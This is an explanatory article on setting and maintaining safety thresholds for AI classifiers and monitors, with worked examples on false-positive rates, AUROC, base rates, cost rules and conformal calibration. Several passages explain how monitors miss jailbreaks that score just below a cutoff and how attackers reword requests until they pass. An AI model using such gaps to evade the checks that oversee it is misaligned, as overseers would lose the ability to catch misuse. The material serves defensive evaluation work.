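# Safety thresholds for AI systems: how they are set on benchmarks and how they drift in deployment

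## What a safety threshold is and what it decides

A safety threshold is a cutoff on a score that some part of an AI system gives each input, such as how dangerous a request looks or a model's confidence in its answer. The cutoff determines whether the system answers or declines, allows or blocks, stays silent or raises an alarm. The score may come from the model itself, from a separate classifier (usually a smaller model that sorts inputs into categories), or from a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations instead of its text. Developers usually choose the cutoff using examples whose correct labels they know. They then apply it to unlabelled traffic that may look quite different, so the error rates in deployment may differ from the ones they chose.

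Safety thresholds differ from the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies, which concern what a model can do and determine whether it needs safeguards at all.

### Three uses

A model that is unsure can decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose, it got 637 right. When the researchers added a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained on 566 questions, got 300 right and got 134 wrong. The researchers hadn't given it a confidence cutoff in that round, but they estimated one from its behaviour. It became gradually more likely to answer as its confidence rose, and at about 77% it was as likely to answer as to abstain. Abstaining reduced the number of wrong answers by 229, but it also reduced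 the number of right ones by 337. The prompt probably explains some of that caution, because it said, falsely, that some questions had no correct option, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. Models often guess instead of abstaining, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute partly to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

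A classifier can also stand between the user and the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology query. When a classifier fires, the request goes to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update that month cut these reroutings by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had made the classifiers strict on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for the model's cybersecurity classifiers, which the company sets to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through.

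The third use is monitoring a long task while it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work unattended for hours. In its auto mode, a classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do real damage before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent looks for a safer route after a single block, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and the user decides what to do next. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

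Auto mode has two kinds of cutoff. One applies to the number of blocked actions. The other applies to how dangerous a single action looks, and it is not a published number. The classifier's fast first stage answers yes or no under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and the wording of that instruction serves as the cutoff.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has scored 1,000 requests between 0 and 1, and people have then checked every one of them. They find 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 10%. The operator blocks everything that scores above 0.7. At that cutoff the classifier flags 80 of the harmful requests and misses 20. It also flags 45 harmless requests and lets 855 through. Three rates follow from these four counts:

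- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- The detection rate, which the literature also calls the true-positive rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that it flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.

An FPR of 5% means that 5% of harmless requests trigger an alarm. The share of alarms that are false can be much higher. In the example it is 36%, because harmless requests are nine times as common as harmful ones, so even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms.

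Moving the cutoff changes all three rates, although the classifier and the requests stay the same.

| Cutoff | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | FPR | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 1% | 50% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 5% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 20% | 95% | 35% |

Choosing a cutoff means choosing an operating point, which is a pair of FPR and detection rate. For example, Anthropic reports that auto mode's fast first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged, and with both in place the system blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of dangerous ones. Adding a stage is not quite the same as moving a cutoff, but both can reduce false positives while increasing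 misses. The false positive rates are based on far more evidence (10,000 real tool calls) than the miss rates (52 dangerous actions).

### The ROC curve and what AUROC leaves out

Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The area under the curve, AUROC, is 1 for a score that separates harmful from harmless perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. Joining the table's three operating points and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94.

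The same quantity has a second definition that needs no curve. If S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ the score of a random harmless one, then

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻).

Pairing each of the 100 harmful requests with each of the 900 harmless ones gives 90,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.94 means that the harmful request scores higher in about 84,600 of them, counting each tie as half a pair.

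Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues against judging monitors by AUROC because its formula contains no cutoff. AUROC averages over every cutoff, including those no operator would use. In the worked example, 0.78 of the 0.94 AUROC comes from the part of the curve beyond an FPR of 20%, where a blocking classifier would turn away at least a fifth of its legitimate users.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of attacks at the same FPR. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Against one family of jailbreaks on the open model Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.942, almost the same as the classifier in the example. At a cutoff meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it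 caught 11% of the attacks, compared with 80% for the classifier in the example. Lowering the cutoff so that the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11% to 100%. Nearly all the attacks had scored in a narrow band just below the original cutoff, so they went unflagged even though they scored higher than most harmless prompts, which is why the AUROC was high. The original attack set repeated one underlying request, but a version with 850 different requests gave nearly the same figures.

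AUROC can also rank two monitors in the wrong order. Gao retrained a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, using an objective that counted only the low-FPR end of the ROC curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the probe detected 81% of refusals instead of 78% at a cutoff set for a 10% FPR, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory and used test data Gao had already inspected, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse. It shows that such a reversal is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

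### Two meanings of calibration

Probability calibration means that a model's scores match how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In threshold calibration, an operator chooses a cutoff so that an error rate meets a target, such as an FPR of 5%. This works even if the scores do not mean anything as probabilities. If the classifier in the example reported the square of each score, the operator could move the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.49 and block the same 125 requests.

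Temperature scaling, a common way to improve probability calibration, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues arrived at a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o. A constant that far above 1 flattens the probabilities considerably, so the model's raw confidence had been much too high. After the correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. But a correction that keeps the cases in the same order doesn't change the ROC curve, so the score gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

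*ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models as classifiers, points out that temperature scaling and similar methods improve probabilities on average but don't guarantee the false positive rate at a particular cutoff. In its example, an operator tunes an email filter to a 1% false positive rate, expecting it to send 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts receive 750.

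### Exchangeability

Expecting a cutoff to keep its error rate on new data usually means assuming that the calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, so that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new harmless request is then equally likely to fall at any rank among the harmless calibration requests. If 5% of those exceeded the cutoff, a new harmless request will exceed it about 5% of the time. Only the harmless cases need to be exchangeable for the FPR to hold, but a detection rate measured before launch carries over only if the harmful cases are exchangeable too.

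*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes deployed classifiers as depending on a closely related assumption, that future inputs will resemble the calibration data. Nothing in the software enforces it. Gao notes that a change in an agent's tasks or behaviour can break exchangeability even when the code and threshold stay the same.

### How the data can change

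Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to set a threshold and the data it is applied to in deployment. Its effect on the error rates depends on what has changed.

The inputs may change when a developer sets a cutoff on carefully written benchmark prompts and then applies it to messages from real users, who make typos, paste in half a document and switch languages. This changes the FPR if harmless requests score differently as a result, and the detection rate if harmful ones do. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, cutoffs set on curated prompts often exceeded their FPR budget on real chatbot traffic.

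The base rate may change, for instance when an organised campaign of misuse begins or ends. If the harmful and harmless requests are still of the same kinds as before, precision changes but the FPR and the detection rate do not. With 10 harmful requests in every 1,000 instead of 100, the 0.7 cutoff still catches 80% of them and still flags 5% of the harmless ones, but its precision drops from 64% to about 14%.

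The meaning of "harmful" may change while the traffic stays the same. Suppose a new policy reclassifies as harmful 20 of the 45 harmless requests that the classifier flagged. The classifier's decisions are unchanged, but its FPR is now 25 of 880, or 2.8%, its detection rate is 100 of 120, or 83%, and its precision is 80%. A revision in the other direction would make the same classifier look worse. Anthropic made such a revision for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, when it changed its rules on biology requests to exempt more benign uses, and it retrained the classifier to match. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) observes that a classifier's decisions follow the policy it learned in training, not the one the operator wants, so an operator who adopts someone else's classifier can face a mismatch from the first day.

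People may adapt to the safeguard. Ordinary changes in traffic can raise or lower scores, but someone who keeps rewording a harmful request until it passes lowers them, so the detection rate falls while the false positive rate (FPR) may not change. If legitimate users learn which phrasings trigger the classifier and avoid them, the FPR falls too, but that drop is weak evidence that the classifier has improved.

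Finally, the scoring model may change, which can shift both the FPR and the detection rate. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After a replacement like this, a score of 0.7 may not mean what it meant before, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

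## Choosing the target error rate from costs, base rates and review capacity

The operator has to decide what a cutoff should achieve before computing it. One way is to assign a weight to each kind of error and minimise the weighted total. Another is to cap the false-positive rate at a level that users will tolerate or reviewers can keep up with, and catch as many harmful cases as possible under that cap. Many developers instead use the cutoff that maximises a summary score on a benchmark, or leave it at 0.5, and so implicitly accept a weighting of the errors that they never chose.

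### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it costs c_FP if it is harmless, letting it through costs c_FN if it is harmful, and correct decisions cost nothing. On average, flagging costs (1 − p) × c_FP and letting it through costs p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general form of this rule that allows correct decisions to have costs too. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%, and the operator should flag many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, so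 its cutoff should fall as the amount rises. By the same logic, a developer who uses one cutoff for every kind of harmful request treats them all as equally bad to miss. The rule also applies to a model that can abstain, with a wrong answer taking the place of a miss.

Most scores are not probabilities of harm, however. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, gives an equivalent rule for any score. Let f₁(s) be how common the score s is among harmful requests, f₀(s) how common it is among harmless ones, and π the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a request with score s is harmful are π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s). Flagging pays when those odds exceed c_FP/c_FN, which means when

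f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (1 − π)/π × c_FP/c_FN.

The left side is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 means the score is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The right side is the cutoff, which rises as harmful requests become rarer. The cutoff also equals the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, because the slope measures how much the detection rate rises for each small increase in the false positive rate.

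A medical screening example from the National Academies uses a disease that affects 10% of the people screened. A false positive takes away 0.05 years of life on average and a missed case 0.5. The best cutoff is the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.9, with 9 being the ratio of people without the disease to people with it. This point is near the middle of most ROC curves and in this example gives a detection rate of 80%. If only 1% had the disease, the best slope would be 9.9, and a positive result would require much stronger evidence, although each error would do the same harm. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) conclude more generally that choosing such a cutoff requires information about the base rate as well as values.

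The first formula has no separate base-rate term because p already reflects the base rate. As a result, p can be wrong when a developer trains a classifier on one mix of requests and deploys it on another. Elkan shows how to correct p if only the base rate has changed. In odds form, the correction multiplies the classifier's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If half the training requests were harmful and the classifier gives a request a 99% probability of harm (odds of 99 to 1), the corrected probability is about 0.1% in traffic where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful.

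### When harm is rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% and detects 90% of harmful requests. Each day it flags about 10,000 harmless requests and only 90 harmful ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. The table shows what happens if the base rate is ten times higher or lower.

| Base rate | Harmful requests | True flags | Misses | False flags | Precision |
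|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | about 10,000 | 8.3% |

The FPR and the detection rate are the same in every row, but precision and the number of misses each change roughly tenfold from one row to the next. The total number of flags rises by only 8% when the base rate goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, so an operator who watched only the volume of flags could easily overlook a tenfold increase in misuse.

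A lower false positive rate (FPR) can offset a lower base rate. In a hypothetical example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of benign interactions. Its precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3% when attacks drop from 1% to 0.1% of interactions, and recovers to 47.4% if the FPR also drops to 0.1%. The paper also suggests running the check only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Because operators rarely know the base rate precisely, it recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

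These calculations assume that the harmless traffic stays the same, but changes in its make-up also affect precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that checks records of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. It had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited would not have revealed these effects, because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples and none of the evaluations varied that share.

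Computer security researchers encountered the base-rate problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that logs a million records and suffers two attempted intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms are real at the same FPR. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

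The workload in that example is modest. An FPR of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day, and 1 in 1,000 means a hundred. Axelsson worried that a security officer who finds that nearly every alarm is false will learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, and relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies seemed to indicate that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. The intrusion rate in the example was also an assumption.

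Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Detectors that used descriptive statistics to find unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close to the target, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors hadn't seen. The service with 10 million requests has much the same requirement as Axelsson's network. For half its flags to be true at 90% detection, it would need an FPR of about 1 in 110,000.

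### Where the cost rule runs short

To apply the cost rule directly, an operator needs probabilities that are accurate at very low values, and few classifiers provide them. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that *ConformalGuard* tested as a phishing filter, returned only 11 different scores, with none between 0 and 0.05. Cutoffs of 1% and 4%, set from different cost ratios, would therefore have flagged the same emails. Checking calibration at such low values also takes a lot of labelled data. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of a million contains about ten harmful ones.

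The operator can often choose a cutoff without calibrated probabilities, which weakens this objection. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and popular type, usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the best cutoff by experiment. With enough labelled examples, the operator can count both kinds of error at each candidate cutoff, weight them by cost and base rate, and choose the cutoff with the lowest total. The operator still needs a base rate and a cost for each kind of error to do this.

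The harm of a miss relative to a false alarm is the harder of the two inputs to estimate. In the example with 10 million requests, the classifier leaves 10 misses and 10,000 false alarms a day. Letting everything through would mean 100 misses, and blocking everything would mean almost 10 million false alarms. The classifier's current cutoff is better than letting everything through if a miss does more harm than about 111 false alarms, and better than blocking everything if a miss does less harm than about a million. A rough estimate within that range is enough to justify using the classifier, but not to set its exact cutoff.

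Catastrophic harm can fall outside the range. If wrongly blocking a request costs one dollar, blocking everything becomes cheaper once a miss costs more than about a million dollars. Helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people would cost far more than that, but most dangerous answers never lead to an attack. The expected cost of a miss is therefore a huge loss multiplied by a tiny probability, and no one has good data on the probability. Shifting that guess by a few orders of magnitude can change the recommendation from running an ordinary filter to closing the service. Developers who over-block on purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, are in effect assigning a high cost to misses without having to state it.

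### Fixing a false-alarm budget

The usual alternative is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then catch as much as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. If α is the false-alarm budget, the operator looks for the cutoff t that solves

maximise TPR(t) subject to FPR(t) ≤ α.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that among all rules with the same false positive rate (FPR), a cutoff on the likelihood ratio detects the most true positives. Setting a penalty for errors and setting a limit on the FPR therefore lead to the same kind of rule, but differ in how the operator picks the cutoff. Gao formulates both approaches for monitors of AI agents and uses the limit. Gao chose it because of false reviews and blocks, but the experiments didn't measure how much harm these cause.

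One argument for a budget over the cost rule is that it doesn't require error costs, calibrated probabilities or a base rate. The operator needs only a score that ranks requests well and a good sample of harmless traffic, which is plentiful. A budget also reflects operators' practical limits. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that deployers can interrupt or review very little of their harmless traffic, so they compare monitors by how much misuse each catches at a false positive rate below 10%. That limit suits their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts, but on 10 million requests a day it would allow about a million false flags.

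Setting a budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the earlier example with 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, a 5% budget leads to a cutoff of 0.7. Compared with 0.9, that cutoff catches 30 more harmful requests and flags 36 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would catch 15 more harmful requests and flag 135 more harmless ones, so stopping at 0.7 makes sense only if a miss is less than 9 times as bad. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, the same budget and cutoff would make sense only if a miss were between about 13,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who keeps the budget at 5% while the base rate falls is in effect treating a miss as increasingly worse than a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

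A classifier that meets the budget can still miss most attacks. The jailbreak detector MTK caught 11% of them at an FPR of about 5%. An overall FPR also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. If 5% of a service's legitimate users are biologists, who send as many requests per person as other users but get all the false alarms, an overall FPR of 1% means that the classifier blocks a fifth of their requests. Gao describes a stricter requirement, that the FPR stay within budget for every group, but doesn't claim to meet it, because several groups had too few examples.

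Where missed attacks matter most, the operator can cap the miss rate instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the share of attacks missed as the risk to control and the share of benign requests passed as the benefit to preserve. This keeps the operator focused on the harm, but checking the cap requires a representative sample of attacks, which is much harder to collect than ordinary traffic.

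### Working back from the reviewers

When people review the flags, their time can limit how many flags the classifier may raise. Suppose a review takes one minute and reviewers spend 80% of an eight-hour shift on reviews, so each handles 384 flags a day. The classifier in the example raises 10,090 flags a day, which would take 27 reviewers. An operator with only ten has to reduce the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.038% and accept the lower detection rate that results. Because almost all the traffic is harmless, the flag rate and the FPR are nearly equal, and the operator can set this limit without knowing the base rate. If the classifier blocks requests automatically, there is no review queue, and the operator has to base the limit on what users will tolerate.

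Refineries and chemical plants have worked with published limits on alarms since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) issued its Publication 191. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, reproduce its ratings, which apply to a single operator:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Rating in EEMUA 191 (1999) |
|---|---|---|
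| Normal running | fewer than 1 | very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 to 2 | manageable |
| Normal running | 5 to 10 | likely to be over-demanding |
| Normal running | more than 10 | very likely to be unacceptable |
| After a major upset | fewer than 10 | should be manageable |
| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | hard to cope with |
| After a major upset | more than 100 | operator very likely to abandon the system |

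The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar targets. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), the 2016 edition's targets are an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes, and less than 1% of the time above that level. The Centre explains that the average reflects the roughly ten minutes an operator takes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond.

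The targets began largely as professional judgement. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering attributes them mostly to the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the publications. Reising and Montgomery describe a later test, which analysed videos of operators in simulator training and found that they took about 49 seconds on average to respond to an alarm. Assuming that operators shouldn't be busy more than 80% of the time, they need roughly one minute per alarm, which is consistent with the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes after an upset.

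Later experiments suggested that operators could manage more. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two Louisiana State University studies that used a pipeline simulator. Students responded as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one, but more slowly at twenty. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers kept up for an hour at rates of up to 25, but a queue began to form at 30. The article calls the EEMUA and ISA targets conservative, but the participants, unlike operators on the job, had no other work to do.

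Many plants miss the targets anyway. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles and found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes. About a third of the consoles met the target for normal running. Every console exceeded the limit of ten alarms in at least one ten-minute period, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The plants tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. Some of the companies also objected that the targets are the same regardless of a plant's size, complexity or degree of automation.

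Overload can have severe consequences. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the UK's safety regulator, HSE, describes how staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before a major incident there. But in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published attempts to reduce the number of alarms and concluded that they had worked less well than people expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information.

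AI systems can use the same method, which is to measure how long a response takes and work back to an alarm rate. The figures themselves don't carry over, because a plant operator handles alarms while running a plant, whereas a content reviewer may do nothing but review. A manageable number of flags is also not enough if almost all of them are false. HSE's principles require every alarm in a plant to be useful and to have a defined response. At a precision of 0.9%, a reviewer who spends a minute on each flag sees a true one about every two hours. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers of health data who faced thousands of statistical alerts a day abandoned them and went back to looking through the data by hand, guided by intuition and what they had heard on the news. They also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts was calm or the system was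 badly calibrated.

### Summary scores and defaults

Many papers choose a cutoff by maximising F1, which combines precision and detection rate in one number. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × true flags / (harmful cases + all flags).

Maximizing F1 implies a particular weight for a miss relative to a false alarm. Flagging one more request that has probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if p is greater than F1/2. At the best cutoff, the operator therefore flags every request whose probability of being harmful exceeds F1/2. By the cost rule, that cutoff is right if a miss is 2/F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio depends on how well the classifier does on the test data, not on how bad a miss would be.

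*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a safety filter on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The best F1 for recognising harmful prompts was 0.971, at a cutoff of 0.60. Choosing the cutoff this way implies that missing a harmful prompt is only 1.06 times as bad as flagging a safe one, a ratio few operators would choose deliberately. A version of F1 that judged the whole system's decisions on both safe and harmful prompts gave a best cutoff of 0.74. The paper warns that a cutoff chosen by F1 may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

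F1 also depends on how common harmful requests are in the test data, which is why Pramod and colleagues don't use it. In the earlier example, F1 is highest at a cutoff of 0.7 when 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, but at 0.9 when only 10 are. The classifier is the same in both cases, and neither type of error has become more or less serious.

Another common choice is the cutoff that maximizes the Youden index, the detection rate minus the FPR. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets cutoffs for guardrail classifiers this way, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, so maximizing it gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight when harmful and harmless cases are equally common, as in that test. Using the same cutoff in traffic where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful implies that a miss is as bad as about 100,000 false alarms.

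The default threshold of 0.5 is just as ambiguous. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy and so use 0.5 implicitly, which makes sense if the two errors are equally bad and the probabilities are accurate for the traffic. When so little traffic is harmful, a classifier with accurate probabilities would hardly ever reach 0.5 and would let almost everything through. If the developer trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and never corrected the scores, 0.5 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1, which again treats one miss as being as bad as about 100,000 false alarms.

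## Computing a cutoff from calibration data

After setting a false-alarm budget, an operator needs a cutoff that meets it. The operator usually starts by running the finished classifier on a calibration set of harmless cases that the developer did not use for training, then sorts the scores and picks a cutoff near the high end. Methods differ in how many harmless cases they allow above the cutoff, and in what the operator can claim about the realised FPR, the false-positive rate on new cases.

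### The plain quantile

The simplest method sets the cutoff so that the share of harmless calibration scores above it equals the budget. With 1,000 scores and a 5% budget, exactly 50 exceed the cutoff. This cutoff is the 95% quantile of the sample, and it is only an estimate, because another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different value. Across such samples, the realised FPR averages about 5.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and exceeds 5% slightly more than half the time.

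*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless. A cutoff was set on each dataset to meet a 5% error limit, but only about half of the cutoffs met it. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five portions of the data, did no better.

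More calibration data tends to bring the realised FPR closer to the budget, but slowly when the budget is small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the realised FPR for a cutoff almost identical to the plain quantile. With n harmless cases and a budget of α, it is Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Its relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so a 1% budget needs ten times as many cases as a 10% budget for the same relative precision. With 100 cases and a 10% budget, the realised FPR exceeds 15% about 5.5% of the time. With 1,600 cases and a 1% budget, it still exceeds 1.5% about 3% of the time.

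### Leaving a margin

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to allow fewer false alarms on the calibration set than the budget permits. Sort the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and flag any new case that scores above the kth. The probability that the realised FPR exceeds α is then at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j).

The cutoff breaks the budget only if the kth score lies below the true (1 − α) quantile, which requires at least k of the n scores to fall below that quantile. The formula for v(k) gives the binomial probability that this happens. The operator picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, the accepted risk that the cutoff breaks the budget. With 1,000 cases and both α and δ at 5%, k is 962, which leaves 38 harmless cases above the cutoff instead of 50.

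The strictest cutoff that the sample can supply is its highest harmless score, where v(n) = (1 − α)^n. If even that probability is more than δ, no finite cutoff qualifies. The operator therefore needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm budget | Minimum harmless cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum number of harmless cases needed to certify an FPR budget is roughly three divided by the budget. The service with 10 million requests a day needed an FPR of about 1 in 110,000 for half its flags to be true, and certifying that rate would take about 330,000 harmless cases.

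A calibration set that meets the minimum size can still be too small. With 59 cases, one unusual harmless request can set the cutoff, and the expected FPR is only 1.7%, so the classifier probably misses harmful requests that it would catch at the permitted 5%. Extra training data does not lower the minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that training data affects the quality of the score, and hence the detection rate, while the bound on false alarms depends only on the held-out harmless cases.

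Those cases also have to be independent. Gao applies the bound to monitors of AI agents and counts tasks instead of records, because ten attempts at one task are not independent. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for even a 10% budget, so the procedure set no cutoff. Gao does not count this as a success, even though a monitor that never fires has an FPR of zero.

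### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It reaches a similar cutoff by ranking each new case among the calibration cases. The common version is called "split" because it uses separate data for training and calibration. For a new case x with score s(x), the operator computes

p(x) = (1 + number of harmless calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

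and flags the case if p(x) ≤ α. This p-value is not the probability that the case is harmless. It measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless case. Exchangeability makes all n + 1 ranks equally likely for a harmless case, so the probability of a flag is at most α. Tied scores can only push that probability down. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the classifier is, but the classifier must be final before calibration starts.

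In its original use, the method produces a set of plausible labels for each case. Each candidate label gets a score that is higher when the label fits worse, such as one minus the classifier's probability for it. The operator sets a limit at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score of the true labels in the calibration set, and includes every label that scores at or below this limit. The conformal coverage, the probability that the set contains the right label, is then at least 1 − α. A classifier with two labels can produce a set with one label, both or neither. A system might act on sets with one label and send the rest to a person. Conformal abstention uses the same idea to decide when a language model should decline to answer.

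### Conformal risk control

Not every error is all-or-nothing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For false alarms, more cautious means a higher cutoff t. The operator chooses the lowest t that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R̂(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(t) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest loss a single case can cause. For false alarms, B is 1 and R̂(t) is the share of harmless calibration cases above the cutoff.

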